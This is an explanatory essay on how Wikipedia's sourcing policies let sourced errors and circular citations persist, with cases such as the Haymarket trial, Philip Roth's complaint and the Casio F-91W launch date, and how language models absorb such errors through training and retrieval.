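# How Wikipedia's sourcing rules and persistent errors affect what language models know

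## Wikipedia's sourcing rules and how language models learn from text

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), it started in 2001, has more than 300 language editions, and gets over 15 billion article views a month. Anyone may copy the text, and companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, copy it in bulk to train their models. Many chatbots also look up Wikipedia articles while answering. An error in an article can therefore reach people who never open it.

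Wikipedia's volunteer editors wrote the rules for what its articles may include. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, leaves editorial decisions to them and steps in only rarely, for legal or safety reasons. Under these rules, editors may not add a statement they know is true unless a trustworthy source has already published it.

### The three content policies

English Wikipedia has three core content policies: verifiability, no original research and neutral point of view. Other language editions share them, as Johnson and Lescak (2022) note in *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research*, but each community decides which sources to trust, and these decisions vary a lot.

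Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires that readers be able to check every statement against a reliable published source. The Signpost, the volunteers' newspaper, quoted a recent wording of the policy in a draft from around the start of 2026: "people can check that facts or claims correspond to reliable sources". "Even if you are sure something is true", according to the same passage, a reliable source must have published it before you add it.

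A statement must have a source, but the article doesn't always have to cite it. For example, the statement that Paris is the capital of France needs no citation. Editors must add an inline citation, meaning a reference at the statement itself, for direct quotations, anything someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, and contentious material about living or recently deceased people. Anyone may delete material that needs a citation and lacks one.

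Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy as it stood in April 2024, a reliable source should be published, independent of its subject, and known for fact-checking and accuracy. Peer-reviewed work usually ranks highest in history, medicine and science. University textbooks, books from respected publishers, mainstream magazines and reputable newspapers also qualify. Personal websites, forum posts, social media and self-published books mostly don't, unless they are by established experts whose work in the field has already appeared in independent publications. A claim that contradicts the prevailing view in a field needs several high-quality sources.

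A source counts as "published" if it is open to the public in some form, which includes documents in a public archive and the inscription on a tombstone. It can be behind a paywall or exist only on paper. Editors can never use Wikipedia itself, sites that mirror it, or publications that rely on it as sources. This rule is meant to prevent circular citation, where editors support a Wikipedia statement with a source that took the statement from Wikipedia.

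Wikipedia editors judge a source for each use instead of relying on a master list of approved publications, so a newspaper that is fine for an election result is a poor choice for a medical claim. They debate doubtful cases on a public noticeboard, and the English edition keeps a summary of past verdicts on the publications that come up most. Johnson and colleagues describe that summary as a record of current consensus that leaves room for exceptions. They cite earlier research that found the median time a source stayed in articles fell by a factor of three once editors had judged it unreliable. Johnson and colleagues also distinguish reliability from neutrality. A government's website is biased, but it is still a very good source for that government's position.

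Editors judge a source by the publication's record and its fit for the claim, but this doesn't establish that the particular sentence is true.

Wikipedia bans original research, which it defines as any fact, analysis or conclusion that no reliable published source states. The April 2024 version of its no original research policy extends the ban to conclusions that editors draw by combining reliable sources. For example, the United Nations aims to maintain peace, and there have been 160 wars since its creation. Joining these facts with "but" implies that the UN has failed, while writing "and since its creation there have been only 160 wars" implies the opposite. Either conclusion would be original research, even though both facts have sources. If one source supports A and another supports B, an editor can add "therefore C" only when a reliable source has made the same argument about the same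 topic.

The preference for secondary sources follows from this. A primary source is original material close to the event, such as a diary, a trial transcript, a breaking news story or a scientific paper reporting its authors' own experiment. A secondary source, such as a review article or a historian's book, reports on or interprets that material. Editors may use a primary source for plain descriptive facts that any educated person could check by reading it, but any interpretation needs a secondary source. An editor who reads a trial transcript and concludes that historians have misread it is doing original research, even if the editor's interpretation is a good one.

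Simple arithmetic is exempt. Editors may add numbers, convert units or work out someone's age if they agree that the result is correct and fairly reflects the sources. They may not compare statistics that rest on different methods. The exemption does not cover mathematical proofs, even those a reader could check line by line. According to *Princ-wiki-a Mathematica* (2024), a paper on editing mathematics articles, adding a proof of a statement is no substitute for citing a reliable source.

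Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy governs how much space each view gets. Editors must cover all the significant views in reliable sources, "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Undue weight means giving a view more space than its share of those sources warrants. Belief in a flat Earth has its own article, but it gets no prominence in the article on the Earth. If the sources heavily favor one view, a neutral article will too, rather than seeking a middle ground.

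In 2024, Wikipedia's original research policy still included a rule of thumb from Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of the site. If a majority holds a view, it should be easy to find standard reference works that support it. If a significant minority holds it, it should be possible to name prominent adherents. If almost nobody holds it, it doesn't belong in Wikipedia, "whether it's true or not, whether you can prove it, or not", except perhaps in some side article.

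### "Verifiability, not truth"

Editors were already arguing about this principle in August 2003, on Wikipedia's verifiability talk page (*Verifiability/Archive 1*, 2003). The dispute was over a sentence saying that *Spam*, a small magazine in the writer Daniel C. Boyer's home town, had given his book a good review. An editor named Martin spent about half an hour trying to confirm this, failed, and removed the sentence. Tim Starling objected that nobody had called the sentence false, that it was plausible, and that most human knowledge is not freely available online. He thought that deleting whatever an editor couldn't quickly check would do more harm by losing information than good by improving accuracy.

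Another editor, SpeakerFTD, replied with a hypothetical case in which someone invents an ancient tribe, the Wikiorians, puts up a website about it and cites the website. No book would contradict the story, because nobody has heard of the tribe. Editors therefore need to ask how good a source is, not just whether one exists. Boyer eventually mailed Martin a photocopy of the review.

By February 2005 an experienced editor had written on the same page that "we question the origin and use of the source, not the claims". The policy later expressed this principle as a slogan. The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth* quotes an opening paragraph of the policy containing the words "The threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth". The slogan was in use by September 2008, when History News Network's *Wikipedia's epistemological methods* (2008) explained it to historians. The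 policy's April 2024 text mentions it only in a footnote, as an earlier wording of the principle.

The retreat changed the tone more than the rule, since editors still can't add something just because they are sure of it. But the slogan was easy to misread. An editors' essay, Wikipedia's *Verifiability, and truth*, explains that a source was always a minimum requirement and never a guarantee of inclusion, and objects that false statements had entered the encyclopedia because a reliable source had printed them. A second essay, Wikipedia's *Verifiable but not false*, argues that finding a detailed claim in a reliable source isn't sufficient reason to repeat it. Neither essay has the force of policy. The policy itself lets editors agree to omit a well-sourced statement, but it doesn't let them add a true statement that has no source.

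### How an edit stands or falls

Almost anyone can edit almost any Wikipedia article, and most language editions don't require an account. On the English edition, software filters block some bad edits before they appear, and automated programs undo others. Editors do the rest of the checking. Any editor can revert an edit, which restores the earlier text, and the person who made the edit can then put it back.

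Wikipedia has no editor-in-chief to settle the dispute, so the two sides are supposed to discuss it on the article's talk page until they reach consensus. If necessary, they can bring in other editors through a noticeboard. Consensus means rough agreement based on Wikipedia's policies rather than a majority vote.

The April 2024 policy requires whoever adds or restores a statement to supply a source. Once an editor has done so in good faith, anyone who wants the statement removed must name a specific fault, such as that the source is unreliable, doesn't support the claim or gets too much emphasis. If the dispute continues, those who want to include the material must win consensus.

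In a hypothetical case, an article says a bridge opened in 1931 and cites a newspaper. The engineer's granddaughter has private letters showing that it opened in 1913, so she changes the date. Within an hour, another editor reverts her change. That editor doesn't need to know anything about the bridge, because only the 1931 date has a footnote and the letters are unpublished. If the bridge had a plaque with the date 1913, she could cite it, because the plaque is public and a date is a plain fact. The editors would then have two conflicting sources and would have to decide on the talk page which one to trust or whether to report both.

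### How a language model learns from the text

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It does this using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless.

Training improves them on a huge body of text, the training corpus. At each position in a passage, the training program looks up how much probability the model gave to the token that really comes next, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. For a passage of T tokens x₁ to x_T, the average penalty, or loss, is

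L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and a token that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process on more text, over trillions of tokens.

If the corpus contains the sentence about the bridge, each pass over it makes "1931" a little more probable after "the bridge opened in". The formula doesn't measure whether the bridge did open in 1931. A document that gives the date as 1913 makes "1931" less probable, and the result depends on how often each version appears in training, how it is worded, and how heavily the developers weight each source (they commonly give Wikipedia more weight than its share of the text). Developers later train the model on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers to make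 it a usable chatbot, but most of its factual knowledge probably comes from the first, much larger stage.

Developers usually get Wikipedia's text from a dump, a copy of all of it at one moment. Johnson and Lescak found that almost all Wikipedia datasets for training language models included every article, whatever its quality or subject. Cleaning programs then strip out formatting, and at least one also removed tables, lists and reference sections. These datasets also leave out talk pages, because they are not articles. A model trained on such a dataset gets a claim such as a bridge's date, but may not get the source cited for it or the editors' dispute over it. The survey covers datasets from 2022 and earlier, and today's developers may clean the text differently.

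A model's knowledge in the weights is what it can state from training alone. The weights hold the accumulated effect of all those nudges, not a library of articles to consult, and they stay the same until somebody trains the model again. With retrieval, the chatbot's software runs a search and copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's input next to the user's question. The model predicts an answer from all of that together, and its weights don't change. If editors correct the bridge's date today, a chatbot that retrieves the article could have it right tomorrow, while the same model without a search goes on producing 1931.

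That makes it hard to trace a wrong answer to its origin. If the model retrieved a Wikipedia article, an investigator can compare the answer with the passage in the model's input. If the model answered from its weights, the wrong date could have come from Wikipedia, the newspaper or any website that copied either one.

### Kinds of error

The year given for the bridge can be wrong for several reasons, and the rules treat them differently. If the newspaper misprinted the year, the article contains a false statement with a real source, and the editor who added it followed the policies. A circular citation looks the same on the page, but it arises when someone adds 1931 to Wikipedia without a source, a reporter copies it, and another editor later cites the reporter.

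An outdated fact was correct when its source came out. For example, a bridge may have been the longest in the country until somebody built a longer one. Whoever writes a hoax knows it is false and invents the bridge itself, just as someone invented the Wikiorians. Wikipedia's policies forbid hoaxes, so a hoax survives only if nobody checks it or if it picks up a respectable-looking source before anyone does.

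Finally, the article may have the bridge and the date right but name the wrong engineer. This is harder to fix than a wrong date, because who deserves credit is often a matter of interpretation, which needs a secondary source. The overlooked engineer's own account doesn't help much. Editors may use a self-published account as a source on its author only if it isn't unduly self-serving and makes no claims about other people. An engineer who claims to have designed the bridge instead of the person credited fails both conditions.

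## Why a sourced error can outlast a correction

The overlooked engineer and the granddaughter with the letters have the same problem. They are right about the bridge, but they have nothing published to cite. Critics who think Wikipedia's rules protect errors can generalize from cases like these in four steps:

1. Editors keep a statement if it has a source they accept as reliable.
2. Reliable sources are sometimes wrong, so some false statements pass this test.
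3. Some facts have never appeared in a reliable source. They exist only in someone's memory, a family's papers or an email.
4. If the false statement has a source and the true one doesn't, an editor who follows the rules keeps the false one and reverts the correction.

Nobody has to be careless or dishonest for this to happen. The editor who reverted the granddaughter applied the policy properly.

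To correct the date, she has to justify both removing 1931 and adding 1913. She must name a specific fault in the source for 1931 and provide her own source for 1913, while an editor who defends 1931 only has to point to the footnote. If she shows that the newspaper got other dates wrong that week, editors may agree to delete 1931, but they still won't let her add 1913 without a source.

Some errors will therefore get stuck. How many depends on how often reliable sources are wrong and how often nobody has published the right answer. If one newspaper misprints a prime minister's birthday, dozens of other sources have it right, but a single newspaper story may be the only source on a small town's bridge. Stuck errors should be more common on obscure subjects for this reason.

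### The bell at St James railway station

An editor on a Wikipedia talk page gave the example of the bell at St James railway station. The editor had learned the truth about the bell from the artist but could not use it in the article.

What an artist tells an editor privately about an artwork is unpublished, so neither readers nor other editors can check it, even though it is hard to think of a better authority than the artist. The other editors have only an account name and a claim that a conversation took place.

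The artist could fix this fairly easily by posting the same information about the bell online. Wikipedia's verifiability policy lets editors cite people's own websites and social media posts about themselves and their activities, within the limits that rule out the overlooked engineer's claim to the bridge. An editor might well be able to cite the artist's post, because strangers could look it up.

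### 300-pound rabbits

Sometimes the evidence against a sourced statement is in the source itself. *A Cautionary Tale about Trusting Numbers from Wikipedia*, a blog post, examines a claim in Wikipedia's article on rabbits that farmers produced an estimated 200 million tons of rabbit meat a year from about 1.2 billion slaughtered rabbits. At those figures, the average rabbit would weigh more than 300 pounds. For comparison, world meat production from all animals was about 361 million metric tons in 2022.

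The 200 million came from a Wall Street Journal blog entry of June 2014 about rabbit heads as a delicacy. It attributed the number to Luo Dong, the director of the Chinese Rabbit Industry Association. Luo also said that China consumed about 30% of the total, and that 70% of China's share, "some 420,000 tons a year", went to Sichuan province and the neighboring city of Chongqing. These numbers don't fit together:

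200,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 42,000,000

That is a hundred times too much. Working backwards from the 420,000 tons gives

420,000 ÷ (0.30 × 0.70) = 2,000,000

If the total is 2 million tons, each rabbit yields three to four pounds of meat, which is plausible. The post's author guesses that a translator made a mistake. Chinese has a single word for ten thousand, so 2 million is "two hundred ten-thousands", which a translator could easily turn into "200 million".

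A newspaper story from two months later also fits the smaller number. China Daily's *Daredevil diners hop along to rabbit restaurants* (2014) put China's rabbit meat production in 2013 at 660,000 metric tons, which is close to thirty percent of 2 million (600,000) and far from thirty percent of 200 million (60 million). The comparison is rough because it sets production against consumption. China Daily also quoted Luo, so its production number may have come from Luo too. The story is therefore weak evidence that Luo was right, but decent evidence that the Wall Street Journal garbled what Luo said.

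Wikipedia's no original research policy exempts routine calculations, which surely include multiplying three numbers. But the multiplication proves only that at least one of the blog's four numbers is wrong, and the misprint could be 420,000. To identify 200 million as the error, an editor needs to know roughly what a rabbit weighs or how much meat the world produces, and the blog entry gives neither. The policy also forbids combining different parts of one source to reach a conclusion that the source doesn't state. Replacing 200 million with 2 million would do that, so on a strict reading it is original research, although editors who all agreed on the number might let it pass.

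Deleting the 200 million figure is much easier to justify. The ban on original research doesn't apply to talk pages, so an editor can set out the calculation there as a reason to distrust the source. The verifiability policy warns that newspaper blogs may skip the paper's normal fact-checking. The reliable sources guideline adds that facts an otherwise reliable source mentions in passing may not be reliable, which applies to a world tonnage figure in a piece about eating rabbit heads. The editor could then add China Daily's number with a citation, but it would cover only China.

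The post's author put the calculation on the article's talk page and filed an edit request, which asks other editors to make a change.

Fixing the article would not fix the copies. LTL, a language school, repeated the 200 million figure in a blog post on Sichuan's spicy rabbit heads and credited the Wall Street Journal. The post's writer calculated that each resident of Sichuan and Chongqing would eat 8.4 tons of rabbit a year, which is more than 20 kilograms a day, and the school still published the figure.

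### Why copies look like confirmation

An editor who searches the web to check the 200 million may find the language school's post and count it as a second source. It is worth working out how big a mistake that is. Probability theory has a simple rule for updating the odds that a claim is true when a new report of it turns up:

new odds = old odds × P(report | claim true) ÷ P(report | claim false)

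The ratio on the right measures how much more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the ratio is 9 for a decent newspaper. (All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative.) If the odds start even, one newspaper report raises them to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A report from a second newspaper that checks the claim for itself multiplies the odds by 9 again, giving 81 to 1, or almost 99%.

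If the second newspaper copied the first without checking, it would have printed the claim whether or not it was true, so its ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

Readers often can't tell whether a reporter copied a claim or checked it. Say there is a 50% chance that the second reporter copied it. Otherwise the reporter checked, and would print the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. The second report's ratio is then (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 1.7. Together the two reports multiply the odds by about 15.5. So even a 50% chance of copying removes most of the second report's value as evidence.

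A circular citation starts from even weaker evidence, because the claim began as an unsourced edit to Wikipedia. Suppose the correct ratio for that edit is 2. A newspaper that copies it adds no evidence, so the ratio should stay at 2, but an editor who sees a newspaper citation will treat it as 9. If five newspapers copy the claim and an editor takes them for independent sources, the apparent ratio is 9⁵, or 59,049, instead of 2.

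Wikipedia's *Verifiable but not false* also argues that editors aren't justified in repeating a claim they know is false, even if five reliable sources repeat it. Its main example is breaking news, where several major papers may carry an early version of events that later reports correct. Wikipedia bans sources that rely on it, but editors can enforce the ban only if they know that a reporter copied from Wikipedia, which reporters often don't mention.

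Language models have a cruder version of the same weakness. The training loss does not account for whether two documents are independent, so a copied "200 million tons of rabbit meat" counts as much as one the writer checked. Developers often remove near-identical documents before training, but a reworded copy like the language school's would probably remain.

### The case for the rule

The rule looks bad in these examples because we chose them knowing the right answers, which the editors on the talk page don't know. They see that an account changed 1931 to 1913 and mentioned some family letters, and a prankster could do the same. The letters are strong evidence for the granddaughter, who has read them, but everyone else has only a stranger's word that they exist.

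Editors can't check whether someone who claims to be a structural engineer is one, and even real experts have rivals, employers and pet theories. The essay *Verifiability, and truth* defends the sourcing rule on these grounds, saying that editors "pass the buck on to third parties who can be trusted" instead of fighting over what each of them believes. Two editors who disagree about who designed a bridge can usually agree on whether page 40 of a book names the designer. Without such a test, disputes would go to whoever had the most free time, which would tend to favor cranks.

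Base rates also favor the rule. Suppose that 95% of sourced statements are true (again, an illustrative number), so that true statements outnumber false ones by 19 to 1. If editors accepted every unsourced correction, they would fix more statements than they broke only if a false statement were more than 19 times as likely as a true one to attract a correction. Experts notice errors in their own field, so a false statement is surely more likely to attract one. But people who misremember, have something to sell or reject the mainstream view also "correct" plenty of true statements. If such people far outnumber the experts with unpublished facts, as defenders of the rule believe, the rule prevents many more errors than it preserves.

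A commenter on *A Cautionary Tale about Trusting Numbers from Wikipedia* gave the rabbit article to two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, and told them to find mistakes. Both caught the 200 million tons figure, and they also found a misspelled drug name and a wrong character name. But both listed a number of other supposed mistakes that the commenter suspected were hallucinations, because the proposed corrections contradicted reputable sources. The commenter didn't check these carefully, and both models are now old. Anyone who had made every proposed change would probably have made the article worse, and requiring sources is an easy way to separate the good corrections from the bad.

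Defenders can add that the rule only delays a true statement until someone publishes it. Wikipedia's essay on when sources are wrong recommends emailing the publisher to ask for a correction, especially when a claim is probably but not certainly false, because this leaves the decision to people with a reputation for checking facts. The granddaughter could write to the newspaper and cite the correction if it prints one. This is good advice, but the newspaper must still exist and be willing to check when an old bridge opened, so for a minor fact the delay could easily be permanent.

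### When editors can leave an error out

Defenders also reply that Wikipedia doesn't force anyone to repeat a falsehood, since editors can agree to leave out a sourced statement. The essay on wrong sources goes further than the policies and argues that editors may treat a source as wrong even when no other source contradicts it, provided they use objective standards and not just their own opinions. It is only an essay, so editors are free to ignore it, but it describes a number of cases where they have used this discretion.

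For example, the article on the construction of the World Trade Center once cited a PBS fact sheet for the claim that 60 workers died. Editors reasoned that more detailed sources would have given such a high toll a lot of attention. They found no other number, so they deleted the claim and left the article without a death toll. Wikipedia's essay on when sources are wrong calls the omission "suboptimal" but better than getting the number wrong.

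Editors can leave out a claim even when several good sources support it. In the article on the Bijeljina massacre, which took place during the Bosnian war, they omitted a damaging detail about the politician Biljana Plavšić that a number of high-quality sources stated as fact. To judge whether those sources were independent, the editors checked where they got the detail, and roughly agreed that its origin was too questionable, however many sources repeated it.

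Editors can best fix an error when somebody has published the right answer, because they can then state it instead of only deleting the wrong one. Many later articles say that The New York Times and The Washington Post both printed the Unabomber's manifesto. Reports from the time show that the Times helped pay for the printing but only the Post ran it. Wikipedia's articles therefore say that only the Post printed it, and they don't mention the mistake.

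Wikipedia editors can struggle to correct an error, even one they suspect, when most of the sources are wrong and none can be used against the rest. Many reliable sources stated as fact that Ulysses S. Grant was arrested in 1872. Most of the editors involved, including the article's main author, found the story suspect, but they couldn't agree on whether they were allowed to say so. They considered deleting the article, but provisionally settled on rewriting it to describe the claim without saying whether it was true. Then, by luck, a new reliable source questioned the arrest, which resolved the dispute.

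In late 2012, Wikipedia's article on priming, the psychological theory that brief exposure to a word or image can influence later behavior, described the effect as real and well supported, in line with the published research. Evidence later mounted that many of the studies could not be replicated. A psychologist who suspected this in 2012 had far less published work to cite than the theory's supporters did, and the essay's author thinks the article was correct to follow the sources at the time "even though we were wrong". That seems right to me as a description of the policy, but it didn't help readers in 2012.

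Editors' discretion to leave out a claim therefore works best on details that an article can do without, such as a death toll or a tonnage. On paper, the rules favor omitting these details when editors deadlock, because the people who want to include disputed material must win consensus. Discretion works badly when the disputed fact is the subject of the article, or when the sources agree and the evidence against them is private. It also does little for someone who wants credit, because deleting the wrong engineer's name from the article on the bridge doesn't add the right one.

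Deletion also leaves anyone who learns about the subject elsewhere, including a language model, without a correction. If editors remove the 200-million-ton figure without replacing it, the language school's post still has the wrong number, and Wikipedia has no correct number to compare it with.

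## Case reports: refused corrections, circular citations and disputes over credit

The two best-known complaints about refused corrections both date from 2012. In both cases, the rules gave the person complaining more latitude than Wikipedia's editors said, which makes these cases more complicated than that of the granddaughter and the bridge.

### The Haymarket trial

In 1886 someone threw a bomb at police who had moved in on a meeting of anarchists and labor activists in Haymarket Square, Chicago. A court convicted eight men of conspiracy. More than a century later, Wikipedia's article on the affair said the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting any of them to the bombing.

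Timothy Messer-Kruse, a historian at Bowling Green State University, was teaching from a textbook that made the same claim. A student asked him what the court had talked about for six weeks if there was no evidence. He couldn't answer, so he read the trial transcript, according to WKYU's *Wikipedia Policies Limit Editing Haymarket Bombing* (2012). On NPR's *Truth And The World Of Wikipedia Gatekeepers* (2012), he said that 118 witnesses had testified, many of them from the anarchist movement, and that there was also chemical evidence and some embarrassed admissions by defendants. He acknowledged that people today might not consider this enough to hang anyone.

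Messer-Kruse deleted the sentence in 2009 and explained why in the edit log. Another editor restored it within minutes and asked for reliable sources, according to Bowling Green State University's *Wikipedia experience sparks national debate* (2012). Messer-Kruse cited testimony from the trial, but the editors wanted secondary sources. He waited until his own book on the trial came out in 2011 and tried again, but that edit lasted five minutes.

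This time an editor invoked undue weight, explaining that if all historians except one said the sky was green in 1888, Wikipedia would have to write that most historians say green and one says blue. *Scholars and spin doctors contend with the emergent wikiorder* (Skomorokh, 2012) reproduced the editor's message.

Messer-Kruse told the story in The Chronicle of Higher Education in February 2012, and it got national coverage. Within about two weeks, other Wikipedia editors had removed the sentence, roughly three years after he first objected to it. By October the Wikipedia article also gave his view of the trial, below quotes from other historians.

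Some Wikipedia editors disputed Messer-Kruse's version of events in the comments on Skomorokh's article. One counted about a dozen edits by him in 2009 and another dozen in 2011, and thought he had given up too easily. Another pointed out that he had tried to cite a blog, and a third had trouble matching his account to the edit history. But the editor Carrite, who had also struggled to change the Wikipedia article, took his side. One of the reverted edits had only removed a claim that friendly fire killed most of the dead policemen, and Carrite said no published source supported that claim.

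The editors seem to have been stricter than the rules. A transcript can settle whether the prosecution offered any evidence, which is close to a plain descriptive fact, unlike the fairness of the trial, which is a matter of interpretation. The undue weight rule doesn't require editors to keep a false sentence. Steven Walling of the Wikimedia Foundation told NPR that when sources seriously disagree, an article should describe the debate. Messer-Kruse also said that he had been publishing in this area since 2003, so he may well have had an article of his own to cite from the start.

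It's harder to say how editors should count historians. Andrew Lih, who wrote a history of Wikipedia, argued on the same program that the new book needed time to win over other scholars, since its publicity said it overturned the standard account. Messer-Kruse replied that good evidence can change minds at an academic conference "on a dime", and that academic encyclopedias had already commissioned articles from him. An editor who isn't a historian can't easily tell which older historians checked the transcript and which copied the "no evidence" line. Messer-Kruse also concedes two of the majority's points, that the prosecutors never accused the defendants of throwing the bomb and that the trial took place amid public hysteria.

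### Philip Roth and *The Human Stain*

Philip Roth's complaint is more famous but weaker. In August 2012, Wikipedia's article on his novel *The Human Stain* had a paragraph about Anatole Broyard, a literary critic with black ancestry who, like the novel's hero, lived more or less as white. It cited a source for the critic Charles Taylor's view that Broyard must have partly inspired the book. It also cited a source for Roth's denial, in which he said he hadn't known about Broyard's ancestry until months after he started writing.

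On August 20 an anonymous editor who claimed to be Roth's biographer deleted the whole paragraph, including Roth's denial. Other editors restored it, and restored it again after the same editor deleted it a second time. On August 25 an administrator wrote to Roth's representative that an author is the greatest authority on their own work, "but we require secondary sources". Roth quoted this reply in *An Open Letter to Wikipedia*, which The New Yorker published on September 7. He wrote that the article had described the novel as "allegedly inspired by the life of the writer Anatole Broyard", but that the real inspiration was Melvin Tumin, a Princeton sociologist. In 1985 Tumin asked whether two students who never came to class were "spooks", not knowing that they were black, and the university investigated him for hate speech. The Associated Press (2012) reported that editors had added Roth's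 comments to the article by the afternoon of September 7.

For *Philip Roth's Complaint about Wikipedia Revisited* (2015), a blogger called Thomas later searched the Wikipedia article's revision history and found no version containing the words "allegedly inspired". The article attributed the opinion to a critic and included Roth's denial next to it. The biographer was therefore asking Wikipedia to hide a published view of the novel rather than fix a false statement.

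The administrator still explained the rule badly. Like the artist who knew about the bell, Roth only had to make his point in public, and he already had, in an interview that the article cited. Cory Doctorow defended the refusal to accept private messages in *Why Philip Roth Had to Explain Himself in the New Yorker* (2012), arguing that editors can't tell whether the person writing to them is really Roth, and that editors ten years later would have even less evidence. Oliver Keyes, a Wikipedia editor and Wikimedia Foundation contractor, asked what would happen if people used private emails to make themselves look better. Keyes also said that Roth had ignored the normal channels and that these were easy to find, but The ed17 and Theopolisme noted in *Editor's response to Roth draws Internet attention* (2012) that the email address was buried in subpages.

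Keyes was angriest at the newspapers that repeated Roth's version without checking it. Dariusz Jemielniak's *Common Knowledge*, an ethnography of Wikipedia, repeated the error too, presenting the incident as an example of the "absurd results" of strict sourcing. Thomas emailed Jemielniak, who agreed that the book had misconstrued what happened. The mistaken account of Wikipedia's treatment of Roth therefore appears in reputable sources, including The New Yorker, the Guardian and an academic book. The correction is in a blog post based on a primary source, so an editor would have a hard time getting it into an article.

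A comment under that blog post describes a case that fits the critics' argument better. A Polish actress told an editor called halibutt that Wikipedia had misspelled her Mongolian surname. The mistake apparently started in the cast list of a sitcom she had acted in as a child, and film websites had copied it. Her evidence for the correct spelling was her own word and her Facebook and LinkedIn pages. halibutt suggested that she give an interview to Wikinews, a sister site, but thought that until then the verifiability rule required the wrong spelling. This was probably too pessimistic, since her own pages could have served as a source, but it shows that even an editor who wants to help can believe the rules forbid a correction.

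### The launch date of the Casio F-91W

The Casio F-91W is a cheap, best-selling digital watch. Casio's *F-91W watches* gives its launch date as 1989, but Wikipedia gave it as 1991 from 2009 to 2019. The wrong year matches the "91" in the watch's name, which may be why nobody questioned it for so long. The BBC, the Guardian and other news organizations also printed 1991, so an editor looking for a source could find several reputable ones. Watch enthusiasts eventually established the right date, and editors corrected the article in June 2019.

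No editor had to misapply a rule here, since news stories rarely name the source of a launch date.

To show that a citation is circular, you have to find the edit that introduced the claim and then check that no independent source made it earlier. The revision history makes the first step easy. The second step means searching for a source that may not exist, which gets harder as old catalogs disappear. Even if no earlier source turns up, some doubt remains, because two people can make the same mistake independently. For example, the name of the F-91W watch could lead several people to assume that it came out in 1991.

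The error about the F-91W's launch date lasted ten years, even though it should have been among the easiest to correct. The watch's manufacturer still exists and has published the date.

### Invented inventors

For more than a decade, Wikipedia had an article about Alan MacMasters, a Scottish scientist who supposedly invented the electric toaster. It said he lived from 1865 to 1927, studied at the University of Edinburgh and had a drunken epiphany, and it included a photograph and a handful of citations. According to Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting*, a prankster made it all up in 2011, naming the inventor after a university friend and hastily photoshopping the picture. Wikipediocracy, a blog by critics of Wikipedia, later interviewed the prankster, and Wikipedia removed the article.

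Wikipedia's article on the quality-adjusted life year also once credited the measure to two fictional economists, who had supposedly developed it in 1956, and academic papers repeated the claim. The measure counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as a fraction, so that health economists can compare treatments. It grew out of work by a number of researchers from the late 1960s onward and got its name in the 1970s.

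Inventors are a good subject for a hoax because readers expect every object to have one, most people don't know who it was, and often there was no single inventor. A fake inventor also has no obvious victim who would object. The actress noticed when Wikipedia misspelled her name, but no living person claims to have invented the toaster.

Other hoaxes have fooled experts. Input describes "Jar'Edo Wens", a supposed Aboriginal god whose name looks a lot like "Jared Owens". The Wikipedia article about him had no sources but lasted until 2015, and by then several published books had discussed him.

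### Who deserves credit for deep learning

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a computer scientist who co-invented LSTM, a type of neural network that was widely used for language before 2017. In many papers and blog posts, including the long survey *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), he argues that the field credits the wrong people for its main ideas.

One of those ideas is deep learning itself, the training of neural networks with many layers. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for their work on it. Schmidhuber traces it back to Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who published a way to train multilayer networks in Soviet Ukraine in 1965. It belongs to a family of techniques called the group method of data handling. In a typical version, the program takes every pair of input variables x₁ and x₂ and fits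 a formula such as

y = a + b·x₁ + c·x₂ + d·x₁x₂ + e·x₁² + f·x₂²

The program tests each formula on data it didn't use for fitting, keeps the best ones, and feeds their outputs into another layer of formulas. It stops adding layers when the error on the test data stops falling. Whether this counts as deep learning is debatable. The program can learn many layers, but it fits them one at a time, while modern networks usually adjust all their layers together through backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error.

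Schmidhuber also claims priority for part of the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's chatbots. In a Transformer, each token i gets a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. To process the token at position t, the model compares a query vector qₜ with the keys so far and takes a weighted average of the values:

outputₜ = Σᵢ softmaxᵢ(kᵢ·qₜ) vᵢ

The softmax function turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. Without it, the sum can be rearranged:

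outputₜ = Σᵢ (kᵢ·qₜ) vᵢ = Wₜqₜ, where Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

So this simplified "linear" Transformer is a network whose weights W change a little with every token. In 1991 Schmidhuber published a system in which one network learned to reprogram another's weights by adding products of vectors in this way, and in a 1993 paper he used the phrase "internal spotlights of attention". In 2021 he, Imanol Schlag and Kazuki Irie published the argument that the two systems are equivalent.

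The algebra is right, but it doesn't determine how much credit Schmidhuber should get. The 1991 system lacked the softmax that lets a Transformer give most weight to a few relevant tokens, and nobody stacked it dozens of layers deep and trained it on much of the internet.

Wikipedia editors have fought over both claims, according to a comment in a thread that Closed Limelike Curves started on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The commenter is a Wikipedia editor who reports having written most of the articles on several machine learning methods. This editor rewrote the article on the group method of data handling with all the mathematical details so that readers could judge the claim about Ivakhnenko. Someone reverted the rewrite a few months later. The restored text described the method as a synthesis of ideas including "Godel's incompleteness theorems", which have no obvious bearing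 on fitting polynomials. The editor also says that Schmidhuber "or his fans" kept adding the phrase "internal spotlights of attention" to the Transformer article, and that the editor kept removing it.

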